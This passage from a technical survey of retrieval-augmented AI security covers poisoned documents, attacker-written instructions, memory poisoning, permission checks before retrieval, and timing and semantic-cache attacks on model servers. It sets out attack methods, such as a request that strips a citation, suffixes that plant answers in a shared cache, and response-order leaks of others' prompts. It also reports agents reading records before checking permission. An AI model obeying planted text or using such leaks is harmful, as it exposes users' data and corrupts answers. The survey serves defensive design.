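where *B* is the largest change in any one token's representation. Since *B* depends on the tokens and not on the sum of money, a large falsification need not move the embedding further than a small one. The proof assumes that the edit leaves the surrounding tokens' representations unchanged, which is doubtful because embedding models usually let neighbouring tokens affect each other.

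Patil tested 174 edits, such as changing a US tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, with two embedding models. The original and edited tax passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and a detector that flagged any embedding shift above 0.05 would have missed all 174 edits.

Patil's alternative extracts each figure, works out what it refers to and compares it with the same figure in other sources. On the Norwegian allowance, such a check would compare the wiki's 900 kroner with the handbook's 700 and mark the wiki page as suspicious. It caught all 430 attacks that Patil generated from real tax documents, while embedding-based defences missed 79–90% of them. However, the system relies on 120 hand-written patterns for things like tax deductions and pension limits, so another field would need its own. It also can't check a figure that appears in only one document, or a false claim without a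 number in it, such as Eve's advice to close the region.

Content checks are therefore better suited to quarantining suspicious documents for human review than to clearing documents. Passing a check shouldn't raise a document's trust level.

### Why software should attach the citations

A provenance record is of little use to a reader who never sees it. If the language model writes its own citations, they are generated text, so anyone who can influence the model can influence them. For example, Eve removed the citation to her document from Copilot's answer with a single request.

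The surrounding software doesn't have this weakness, because it selects the chunks that go into the context and has their identifiers. It can print the links itself and copy the source, version and trust level from the signed records, so no wording in a retrieved document can remove an entry from the list of links.

Training models to cite better helps reduce accidental citation errors. In *GenProve* (2026), older models such as Vicuna-7B often failed even to follow the required citation format. Newer models did much better, and a model trained for the task did best. But a trained model still reads the attacker's text, so a request like Eve's might make it leave out a source.

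The software's list has the opposite flaw, since it includes everything the model received, whether or not the model used it. With 20 chunks in the context, few readers would check them all. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes shortening the list by looking for a small set of sentences that produces the same answer when the model gets only those sentences. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Sentences chosen by asking a model which ones it used, or by their similarity to the question, may fail this test.

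Searching for such a set takes extra computation, so it suits important answers more than routine ones. The search also shows only that the sentences are enough to produce the answer. Eve's report alone would have passed, because it was enough to produce her false figures. A sensible display would mark the tested sentences and keep the complete list underneath.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

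When someone reports a false answer, the operator has to find the passage responsible and then everything else the same source supplied. Two published methods are designed to find the passage without any record made when the document was admitted. RAGForensics retrieves the candidate passages again and asks a language model to judge each one. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, its developers report a detection accuracy above 97%. RAGOrigin, presented in *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each passage by its search rank, relevance and influence on the answer, then clusters the scores to separate the poisoned passages from the rest. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the characters responsible, which would help if someone had added one false sentence to a long and otherwise accurate wiki page.

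RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both rely on inference and need language-model requests for every investigation. RAGtrap replaces part of this work with a lookup. It computes a suspect chunk's hash and uses it to find the source recorded at admission. A second index lists everything else from that source, so the operator can remove it without affecting other text. The usual alternative, deleting whole documents, also removes legitimate passages. But RAGtrap can't tell which chunk is false, so an operator would still need a person or a method like RAGForensics to identify the suspect chunk.

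The lookup fails if the suspect text differs by even one byte from what the gate admitted. Kapelinski and Kreutz advise logging the identifiers of the chunks behind each answer and reading the text back from the store, instead of copying it from the answer. The lookup also returns no source when two sources supplied identical text. An attacker could exploit that by submitting the same false passage from two accounts, so listing both sources would be safer.

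Operators also need to choose carefully what counts as a source. If the whole wiki is one source, a single malicious edit could lead them to remove every honest page on it. Recording the editor's account as the source avoids this.

### Text that the system writes back

Bob's planning memo, which repeated Copilot's false figures, would pass every check described so far because Bob is a real director with a valid key. His signature would even give Eve's figures a director's authority.

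An admission gate should therefore treat model output as untrusted, whoever saves it. The record for a generated text should list the identifiers of all the chunks in the model's context, and the text's trust level should be no higher than that of the least trusted chunk. If the company later revokes Eve's report, it can use these identifiers to find the memo. A person could raise the trust level, but only after checking the figures against an independent source, since asking the assistant again might return the memo.

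The same rule applies to an agent's memory, the notes it stores about earlier work and retrieves for later tasks. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in this memory to change what an agent later retrieves, plans or does. MINJA needs only ordinary queries, so someone without permission to write documents can still plant text by getting the agent to write it. A check that covers uploaded files but not the agent's own notes would miss such text.

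Enforcement is easiest when the assistant saves the text itself, because the software can attach the record automatically. But if Bob retypes the figures into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet will have no link to Eve's report. The gate will process it as a new document by a trusted director, and only comparing it with the genuine sales records could reveal the problem.

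## Enforcing permissions and tenant boundaries during search

A document can be genuine and correctly signed and still be closed to the person asking. The board file in the travel example was accurate, but a search that ranked by similarity alone passed it to a sales clerk. Preventing this takes a second test. For a query *q* from a user *u*, Arceo and Narsing define secure retrieval from a corpus *D* as the set

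$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \wedge\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\},$$

where θ is a minimum relevance score, ∧ means "and", and *P* is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. The board file scores 0.86 for relevance, but the policy denies it to the clerk, so it stays out of the set.

### Why code should check before the model reads

The system has to apply *P* before it assembles the context. Once the directors' rate is in the context, it stays hidden from the clerk only if the model follows its instructions, and the clerk can keep rewording the question. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that the model may leak anything it receives. DZone adds that forbidden text can end up in logs and traces even when the answer omits it, and advises keeping even the titles of forbidden documents from the model. The application has to check permissions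 because, as *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) notes, it selects the extra text, not the user.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate that applies fixed rules about roles and relationships. The gate doesn't take the request as input, so a persuasive request can't change its decision.

Fixed rules need exact labels, which take a lot of work to maintain, so some designers use a language model to enforce permissions instead. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each open only to certain character classes. For example, a wizard may read about Fireball but not about the healing spell Cure Wounds. A language model screened queries and answers against a description of the user's role. For comparison, a static filter matched the role against each spell's labels.

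The model-based filter reached an F1 score of 0.83–0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.93–0.94 for the static filter. F1 combines the share of blocked queries that should have been blocked with the share of forbidden queries that the filter caught. With the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER caught 91% of the 261 forbidden queries and missed about 23, while the static filter caught 98%.

Even this comparison makes the learned filter look better than it should. Lorenzo and colleagues explain that the static filter lost points when the search failed to find a relevant spell, or when the model answered from its training data. Neither is a permissions error, and the second would be rare with a company's private files.

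The models in that test were small and are now old, but newer ones still misjudge authority. In *SudoBench* (2026), which pairs authorised requests with unauthorised ones, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents often read a record before checking whether they were allowed to. A checklist of what to verify brought every model's score to at least 97.2% on the 12 tasks with restricted records. Such a checklist is worth adding to an agent's instructions, but it does not replace an access-control list, for which even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable.

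### Whose rights the search uses

In the formula, *u* must be the person asking. If the search service substitutes its own broad account, it becomes a confused deputy, and the policy permits every document. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore rejects service accounts with broad access. It also requires a fresh permission check at every retrieval, because an agent may search many times during a task and hand parts of it to other agents.

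The system needs to pass the user's identity through to the index. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one pipeline that copies each document's permissions into the index as identifiers from Microsoft's login service. When a query arrives, the search filters documents by the user's identifiers.

Developers often give agents a wide set of tools and credentials at the start, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes to the appeal of flexible agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026) adds that these credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so an injected instruction only has to redirect an agent that has already passed an access check.

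Suppose a helpdesk agent answers customers' tickets using an account that can also read the company's contracts. A customer writes a ticket asking for another customer's prices, and the agent looks them up and posts them in its reply. Every permission check succeeds because the account is allowed to read the contracts. If the agent searched with the customer's rights, the search would return nothing.

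Shared channels complicate matters further. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that agents in shared workspaces check permissions at retrieval but not at output, where several people may read the answer. If a director asks about travel rates in a channel that the clerk also reads, the director's rights permit the board file and the clerk sees the result. The policy test should then cover the whole audience *V*:

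$$P(v,d)=\text{permit}\quad\text{for every } v\in V.$$

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies this rule to the stored notes of AI agents. If the system can't identify everyone in the audience, it uses only public items. People then miss some material they are entitled to see, and one outsider in a channel limits the assistant to what that outsider may read. A sensible assistant would offer to answer the director privately.

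### Filtering before or after the search

Pre-filtering applies permissions during the search, so the search ranks only passages the user may read. Post-filtering searches everything and then discards what the user may not read. According to the documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, post-filtering is the most common approach. The pipeline fetches candidates from the vector database, checks each one with the permission service, and passes the permitted ones to the model.

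With the threshold θ in the formula, the order of the tests doesn't affect the result. It does in most systems, because they return the *k* best passages instead of everything above a threshold. In the travel example with *k* = 2, post-filtering fetches the false wiki page and the board file, then drops the board file, so the model receives only the false figure of 900 kroner. Pre-filtering removes the board file first, so the finance handbook takes second place and the model receives both 900 and 700. It might still choose the wrong figure, but it could report the disagreement.

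If the search fetches *n* candidates and the user may read a share *p* of them on average, then

$$\text{expected survivors}=np,\qquad \Pr(\text{no survivors})\approx(1-p)^n.$$

If a clerk may read 2% of the corpus and the system fetches 20 candidate passages before checking permissions, the clerk will get 0.4 passages on average. The chance of getting none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To return five passages on average, the system would have to fetch 250 candidates and check permission for each.

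This calculation assumes that a document's rank is unrelated to whether the clerk is permitted to read it. The clerk will often do better than this, since clerks mostly ask about their own work. The clerk will do worse on a topic where nearly all the closest documents are confidential, even if a permitted document answers the question.

Pre-filtering excludes forbidden items before the search selects its results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* compared it with a search that ignored permissions, using 10,000 synthetic histories. Pre-filtering raised recall, the share of relevant permitted items returned, by 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1, because forbidden items no longer took up any of the five places in the results. Removing forbidden items after the search would not have recovered the permitted items they displaced.

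*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more alarming figure from Namboothiri, that post-filtering exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. A working filter that runs before context assembly lets no forbidden text reach the model, so the figure may count forbidden passages among the fetched candidates. If so, 86.1% is the share of queries in which confidentiality depended on the filter having no bugs. Namboothiri holds that permissions should define the set of candidates before any similarity search, and post-filtering fails that standard even when it leaks nothing.

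One advantage of post-filtering is that it can use live permissions. A pre-filter relies on permissions copied into the index, which can be hours old. Corkrean (2026) recommends a fast, coarse pre-filter, for example by organisation, followed by a bulk check of the remaining candidates against the live permission system.

A stricter version would pre-filter on the full copied permissions and then check the few selected passages against live permissions. The live check would catch a file whose access was withdrawn this morning. A user granted access this morning would have to wait for the index to update, which is annoying but leaks nothing.

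### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing built their design into OGX, an open-source server for AI applications, and tested it with invented finance, engineering and legal departments as tenants. Each tenant had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in topics. They sent 300 legitimate queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. Another 90 probes contained injected instructions, for example to override the rules or impersonate another role.

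Without permission checks, 98–100% of the cross-tenant probes returned at least one chunk belonging to another tenant. The injection probes retrieved other tenants' data in 56 or 72 of 90 cases, depending on the set-up. The injected wording wasn't needed, since plain questions leaked data more often. With checks, neither kind of probe retrieved another tenant's data, and the wording made no difference because access did not depend on it under the policy.

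The design guarantees the zeros as long as four assumptions hold, so they mainly confirm that the code works as intended. The login service, which the experiment replaced with a simple stand-in, must match every user to the right tenant. Each document must receive its ownership label when it enters the corpus, and nobody may change that label afterwards. The vector database must apply its filters correctly. Finally, the design assumes that the model may leak whatever it receives, so all isolation has to happen before context assembly.

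Arceo and Narsing's threat model excludes timing and cache attacks, a compromised server, an insider who operates the infrastructure, and model extraction. Their design also can't stop a model from repeating facts it learned in training.

The permission checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login service took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. Generating an answer took several seconds, so users would not notice the added delay.

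Either the user's own program or the server can control the loop of searches and model calls. Neither design leaked anything in tests with checks on, but a user who modifies the program could skip its checks. Moving the loop to the server closes that gap, but adds about three seconds per request and roughly halves throughput under heavy load. That is a large slowdown for a single company's trusted staff, but it is hard to avoid when the tenants are competitors.

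The test also shows that post-filtering can scale badly. The test database, sqlite-vec, could not apply permissions during the search, so the system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and filtered them afterwards. The middle column below applies the formula *np* to a tenant who owns 20 chunks and whose search fetches 25.

| Chunks in the corpus | Expected survivors, of 5 wanted | Measured recall |
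|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The measured recall matches the formula's prediction if the tenant's collection stays the same size while everyone else's grows. This is a harsh case, because if all tenants grew at the same rate, *p* would stay constant and so would the number of survivors. But a small customer on a large shared service is in roughly the position the table describes, and would find the assistant useless even though no data had leaked. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus.

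### Separate indexes and the cost of copies

A designer can also give each tenant its own index. The security organisation OWASP lists "vector and embedding weaknesses" among the ten main risks for language model applications. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* links this entry to leaks between tenants and to attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings. According to Lorenzo and colleagues, OWASP stresses building access rules into the retrieval system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that access rules on a document do not protect its embedding, so the vector store needs its own permissions.

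Vector databases offer several ways to separate tenants, from namespaces (named compartments within one service) to ordinary database permissions. The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Where permissions take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | In the choice of index | Duplicate copies of shared documents |
| Shared index with pre-filtering | During the search | Needs a database that can filter while it searches |
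| Shared index with post-filtering | After the search | Missing results, or far more candidates to fetch |
| Row-level security | In the database, on every query | Timing can reveal hidden rows |

Separate indexes suit tenants that share no documents, such as two customers of the same software company. A bug in a filter can't return the other customer's chunks, because they aren't in the index, though sending a query to the wrong index would still expose them. Departments of one organisation share many documents, so separate indexes would store many duplicates. A staff handbook that forty departments may read, for example, would be stored forty times.

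In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) look for a compromise between storage and speed. They measure storage amplification, which is the number of embeddings stored divided by the number in the dataset, and query amplification, which is the average search cost divided by the cost with a separate index for each role. A single shared index has the lowest storage amplification, while separate indexes have the lowest query amplification.

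Consider a hospital with 6,000 chunks of clinical notes for physicians, 3,000 of billing records for administrators, and 1,000 that both may read. One shared index stores 10,000 embeddings. Separate indexes store 7,000 and 4,000, a storage amplification of 1.1. The extra search effort in the shared index depends on what Han and colleagues call the inflation factor,

$$\lambda=\left\lceil\frac{\text{embeddings in the index}}{\text{embeddings in the index that the role may read}}\right\rceil,$$

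where the brackets mean rounding up. For administrators, this is 10,000 / 4,000, rounded up to 3. A search that would otherwise keep 100 candidates in play has to keep 300 to find permitted results as reliably.

The EffVeda method first sorts embeddings into blocks, each holding embeddings open to exactly the same roles. It then improves the layout within a storage limit set by the operator. Copying a block into another index uses storage but can keep that index free of forbidden material. Merging two blocks needs no extra storage but may mix permitted and forbidden embeddings. At each step, EffVeda picks the change that saves the most search effort relative to the storage it uses.

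The system first searches the indexes that contain only material the user is permitted to see. It looks further into a mixed index, which also contains restricted material, only if that index's *k*-th candidate is closer to the query than the *k*-th best result so far.

In tests on three datasets with one role per query, EffVeda answered queries 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as an earlier method called SIEVE and 8.5 to 32.6 times as fast as another called HoneyBee. A single index with post-filtering still uses fewer resources for users who are allowed to read most of the corpus. EffVeda optimises resource use, though, and a mixed index relies on its filter to keep documents confidential. An operator could allow an index to mix data from one customer's departments but not from different customers.

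### Row-level security in the database

Some databases can enforce permissions themselves. With row-level security, an administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies the rule to every query from the users it covers. If a developer forgets to add a permission filter to a new search feature, the database still withholds the rows those users aren't allowed to see.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, recommend keeping documents, embeddings and permissions together in the PostgreSQL database. In their simulation of filter bugs, they report that tenants' data leaked in two of 1,000 queries when application code did the filtering, and in none when the database did. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence for row-level security, but two leaks in a simulation are thin evidence. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print also names the tenant in its search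 condition, which a developer has to write each time and could leave out. An actual row-level rule would not depend on that condition.

In their tests on 50,000 documents, a search limited by tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds in the combined database, compared with 1.77 milliseconds when the application had to merge results from two tables. The combined design can also update a document and its embedding in one step, so a search never finds new text with an old embedding.

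Row-level security can leak information about hidden rows through response times. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, explain that PostgreSQL may run certain parts of a user's query over all rows before it applies the security rule, to use an index and answer faster. The user receives only permitted rows, but the response takes slightly longer if hidden rows matched. The researchers could reconstruct entire hidden records from many such timings. Two search engines, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, leaked hidden text through relevance scores that depend on statistics of the whole collection.

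Espiritu and Cash conclude that post-filtering is fundamentally flawed where users can send expressive queries, such as searches for a range of values. An attacker can do much less with an assistant that only turns a question into an embedding than with an agent that writes database queries at the user's request. Where tenants might attempt such attacks, separate indexes are safer, because the timings and statistics of one index then don't depend on another tenant's data.

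### Linked documents and wrong labels

Some systems store documents as a graph of linked items. A search finds a few starting points by similarity and then follows their links. Checking permission only at the starting points is not enough, because the links may lead to restricted documents. In DZone's example, a public support ticket links to a private report on what went wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every step. DZone recommends attaching permissions to the links as well, since even the existence of a link can reveal information.

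These checks are only as good as the labels they read. Liu and colleagues report that defences for combined vector and graph search remain vulnerable when random errors affect 5–10% of the labels. To see why a small error rate matters, suppose that 5% of an organisation's confidential chunks wrongly carry the label "everyone", and that a question closely matches 20 confidential chunks. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is open to the asker is

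$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

Real errors tend to come in groups, for instance when a program fails to copy the permissions of a whole folder. Questions about that folder then leak a great deal, even though most questions leak nothing. A random sample of permission labels could easily miss the problem, so an operator should compare every label in the index with its source. The search should also deny access to any chunk without a label, as OGX does by default.

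A live check at the source catches labels that were copied incorrectly, but it can't catch permissions that were already wrong at the source. If the board's secretary mistakenly shares the directors' folder with all staff, the policy permits the clerk to read it, and the search will return the board file.

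## Isolating caches and making deletions take effect

A permission check during search protects a document only if a search takes place. Retrieval-augmented systems reuse earlier work to save time and money, so they may answer from a cache without searching. Suppose a director asks the assistant for the daily travel allowance in Norway, and it correctly answers 1,600 kroner from the board file and stores that answer. A minute later, the sales clerk types the same question word for word and receives the stored answer, even though the system checked only the director's permissions.

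Deletion has a similar weakness, because removing the board file from its folder does not remove the copies that the system has already made. These copies sit in five places:

| Store | What it holds | What finds an entry | Who often shares it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | The model's intermediate computations for the start of a context | Exactly the same opening text | Everyone on one model server or account | A fast response reveals what someone else sent |
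| Semantic cache | Finished answers | A similar enough question | All users of the application | A user gets another person's answer, or a planted one |
| Cached search results | Lists of passages, sometimes with their text | The same query | All users of the application | A user gets passages found with another person's rights |
| Conversation state | Earlier questions, answers, passages and tool results | A conversation identifier | Everyone in the conversation | Old text stays after the user loses access to it |
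| Index | Embeddings and passages | Closeness to the query | Everyone whose searches it serves | Deleted entries stay on disk |

### How a fast response reveals someone else's text

Before a language model produces its first word, it computes a set of numbers for every token in the context. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two contexts with the same opening have the same numbers for that opening, and a server can reuse them. The serving program vLLM cuts the text into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and computes a key for each block with a hash function *H*:

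$$h_0=H(\text{block}_0),\qquad h_j=H(h_{j-1},\ \text{block}_j).$$

Each key includes the previous one, so a match starts at the first token and ends at the first block that differs.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters produced the first token of its answer in 32.8 milliseconds when 2,119 tokens were already in the cache, instead of 149.6 milliseconds. Users can measure this difference, so if customers share a cache, a customer who gets a fast response to a text they have never sent before can tell that someone else sent it recently.

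Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for such sharing in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent by chance. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt, and a second account then sent one with the same first 95% and recorded the time to the first token. They collected 250 of these times and 250 for entirely new prompts, then tested whether responses to the partly repeated prompts started sooner, at a significance level of one in 100 million.

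Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven because of its embedding model, and a retrieval system may send every document and query to such a model. OpenAI's chat model shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as its documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

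Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess at a long text, but they could not recover an unknown one because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because each guess enters the cache and the next attempt may find the attacker's own text. Short prompts gave little signal, so a bare question is fairly safe, but a context with 20 retrieved passages is long enough for a timing attack.

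In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided the timing problem by observing the order of responses instead. SGLang, another serving program, serves waiting requests sooner if more of their opening is in the cache, and one extra cached token is enough to change the order. The attacker uses a local language model to propose likely next tokens, then sends a group of dummy requests, requests containing the candidate tokens, and more dummies. The response to a correct candidate arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the responses to wrong ones arrive last. Repeating this reveals the prompt one token at a time.

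The researchers report that their attack on a local server running Llama 2 succeeded 95% of the time without prior knowledge of the prompt, and 99% of the time when they knew the application's template and only had to find what the user had filled in. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts attacked without prior knowledge, they recovered only 56 completely and another 102 in part. With the template, they recovered 170 completely. In one case, they needed 60 requests to find a user's gender, age, weight and height.

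The attack is harder on a public cloud, where a guess may go to a different processor from the one that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues did not test it there. Recovering a whole prompt without prior knowledge took an average of about 1,500 to 4,800 requests, not counting the dummy requests, so a limit on requests would slow an attacker.

Addagada calculates that guessing an unknown block of 16 tokens would mean trying about 10⁸³ combinations. But if the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are 10⁸ possibilities, and an attacker can check whether a particular number is in the cache with a single request. Retrieval-augmented systems resemble the second case because the application puts the same template around every query. Someone who already has a copy of a contract, and can reproduce the text that precedes it in the context, could also find out whether a competitor's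 assistant has just retrieved it.

### Provider limits and tenant salts

Most large providers now restrict who shares a prefix cache. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, list these policies:

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | 5–60 minutes |
| Anthropic | One workspace | The session |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Not disclosed |
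| Amazon Bedrock | One account | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | One project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| vLLM, run by the operator | Everyone, by default | No fixed limit |

These limits separate the provider's customers, but not the customers' own tenants. If a software company serves fifty tenants through one OpenAI organisation, all fifty can share a cache. *KeyPooling*, a study listed by the AI security-testing company Promptfoo, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway set-ups that deliberately pooled them.

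An operator who runs the model server can separate tenants with a salt, a secret value that goes into the first key:

$$h_0=H(\text{salt}_{\text{tenant}},\ \text{block}_0).$$

Every later cache key depends on the first, so salting the first one separates the whole chain, and one tenant's guess can no longer match another tenant's text. vLLM added an optional salt after the disclosure of a timing vulnerability in 2025. The server should derive the salt from the tenant's login and a secret key, because tenants who could choose their own salts could copy another tenant's.

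Computing the salt takes about a microsecond, so nearly all the added delay comes from users no longer sharing cached entries. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 2.3–8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3–38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Separating caches by tenant instead of by user should add less delay, because colleagues could still share entries.

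Addagada proposes adding the salt later in the chain, at the first block that contains private text. In a retrieval-augmented system, that would be where the operator's instructions end and the retrieved passages begin. Addagada estimates from other measurements that a context with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing. vLLM would need a new setting to support this design. Any tenant could still test guesses about the operator's instructions, so they must not contain secrets.

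CacheSolidarity lets users share more of the cache. It records who created each entry, and once a second user reuses an opening, only the owner may reuse what follows it. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache per user. But an attacker can still confirm a guess if it is right the first time and nobody else has reused that opening. They report that this works for 3.24% of prompts on average when the attacker has to guess with a language model. An attacker who already has the contract needs only one guess, so salts are safer where the tenants are competitors.

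Other designs share only the entries that look harmless. *CachePrune* (2026), for example, protects tokens that the system has identified as sensitive, so any that the system misses remain exposed. Pennas and colleagues found that the timing difference disappears under heavy load, but operators can't rely on this because an attacker can wait until the load drops.

A prefix cache reuses the computations for an identical opening, which does not change the model's output, so it can leak text but cannot corrupt an answer. Newer caches reuse the computations for a passage wherever it appears, which is useful for retrieval because the same passage may follow different text each time. This kind of reuse can change the output, and *HijackKV* (2026) investigates how attackers can exploit it to take over what the model writes. The stored computations need as much protection as the text itself, since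 *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that someone who obtains them can rebuild what the user typed.

### When a similar question returns the wrong answer

A semantic cache saves more computation than a prefix cache because it skips both the search and the model. The system embeds each question and compares it with the questions it has already answered. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the system returns the stored answer. This is how the clerk received the directors' rate. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the two questions were identical and the right answer depended on who was asking.

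A loose threshold causes errors even among users with the same rights. Let *c* be the share of incoming questions for which a stored answer is correct, and *h* the share for which the cache returns it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, show that

$$\text{share of returned answers that are wrong}\;\ge\;1-\frac{c}{h}.$$

If an answer is correct for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 3%, it is wrong for at least a third of the people who receive it.

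Zhang and colleagues also show how to cause such errors on purpose. The attacker picks a question that other users are likely to ask and writes a different prompt containing harmful instructions. A program then searches for a suffix that moves the prompt's embedding close to that of the chosen question, using a public embedding model in place of the system's own. The attacker submits the prompt with this suffix as an ordinary user. The system stores its answer and returns it to the next person who asks the chosen question.

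This attack lets someone corrupt answers without permission to write documents. Signatures and admission checks on the corpus do not stop it, because the false text never enters the corpus.

The test used 50 questions from Natural Questions. GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, returned the planted entry for 86.9% of the victims' questions. Amazon's caching service did so for 80.6% and Microsoft's for 88.3%. When the attacker's stand-in embedding model differed from the real one, the attack still worked in 50–87% of cases. In a demonstration with a financial agent, the planted answer included an order to sell 5,000 shares, and a victim who asked about market news triggered the sale. The success rates apply to questions the attacker chose in advance, so they don't mean that most of a company's questions would return planted answers.

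Salts work poorly in a cache that matches questions by their embeddings. A salt works in a prefix cache because the hash function turns any change in the input into a completely different key, whereas an embedding model is designed to place similar texts close together. Zhang and colleagues added a secret random string to every question before embedding it, which lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Dividing the cache does work, because a question can then only match earlier questions in the same partition. Giving each user a separate partition prevents users from planting answers for one another, but it also leads to fewer hits and many duplicate entries.

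Partitions also prevent timing leaks between users. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that attackers can use response times to infer private prompts from both semantic and prefix caches. A rough guess can be enough with a semantic cache, since the attacker's question only has to resemble the victim's.

### A safe cache key

One partition per user is wasteful if two hundred clerks with the same rights ask the same questions. A compromise is to let people share answers only if everything that should affect the answer is the same. For the travel example, the partition key could contain these fields:

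| Field | Clerk | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Company A | Company A |
| Permission set | Staff | Staff, directors |
| Corpus version | 418 | 418 |
| Model version | 7 | 7 |

The server hashes the four fields together, with a separator between them so that two different combinations cannot produce the same hash input. It compares questions by similarity only within the resulting partition. The system therefore no longer matches the clerk's question to the director's cached answer, and instead runs a new search with the clerk's rights.

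When the finance department raises the Norwegian rate from 700 to 750 kroner, the corpus version becomes 419 and the old answers no longer match. The version must also change when someone edits a document's permissions. Otherwise, if the owner closed a file to staff, the clerk's permission set would stay the same and the old answer would still match. The model version should cover the embedding model and the operator's instructions as well as the language model.

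The tenant and permission set must come from the login service, since a user could falsify them in the request. Some answers, such as how much leave someone has left, depend on the individual, so their cache keys also need the user's identity. A corpus that changes every few minutes would make the cache nearly useless, but giving each collection its own version number can reduce the problem.

With this key, one clerk can still plant an answer for another. If a stored answer can trigger an action, such as a share sale, the operator should use one partition per user or no semantic cache.

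### Search results and conversations

A cache of search results needs the same fields in its key. If the clerk's query retrieved a list cached for the director, removing the board file from it would leave the clerk with too few passages, as in post-filtering. The cache should also store passage identifiers instead of text, so that the system has to fetch each passage again and can't retrieve one that has been deleted.

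Conversation state is easy to overlook because it seems to belong to one person. The system saves earlier questions, answers, retrieved passages and tool results, and puts them back into the context at each turn. Arceo and Narsing warn that conversations often continue without a new permission check. Suppose the director leaves the board at noon but continues a conversation from that morning. A new search would no longer return the board file, but the conversation still contains its text. Sharing the conversation with the clerk would also reveal that text without a permission check.

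Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations separately for each tenant and checking permissions at every turn. Their OGX server filters database queries by the current user's attributes, so a user can't open a conversation just by knowing its identifier. The permission check also has to cover text the model wrote. If the system removes the board file but keeps an earlier answer that quotes it, the directors' rate is still in the context. The provenance record for generated text lists every passage in the model's context, so the system can drop such an answer when the user loses access to any of those passages. Summaries of long conversations need the same treatment.

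### How long a withdrawn document stays available

Suppose the owner of a file withdraws access at time 0. The index applies the change after a delay *D*, so a search just before *D* can still return the file. If the system keeps search results for a time *S*, it can still use that result until just before *D* + *S*. An answer that it generates at that point stays in the answer cache for a further time *A*. The longest possible exposure is therefore

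$$E=D+S+A.$$

Microsoft gives 24 hours as the upper limit on the index delay for some sources connected to Copilot. Adding a one-hour search cache and a 12-hour answer cache brings the total to 37 hours. Cutting the index delay to three minutes, about what ConfusedPilot measured for deleted files, would still leave just over 13 hours. The formula also assumes that entries expire at a fixed time. If every hit resets an entry's expiry time, a popular answer may never expire.

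Putting the corpus version in both cache keys shortens the exposure to *D*, because the old entries become unreachable as soon as the index applies the change. It can't shorten the exposure further, because the version number changes only when the index does.

To remove the index delay as well, the system has to repeat the live permission check just before it shows an answer, and discard the answer if any passage behind it is gone or closed to the user. The longest exposure is then

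$$E'=\delta+g,$$

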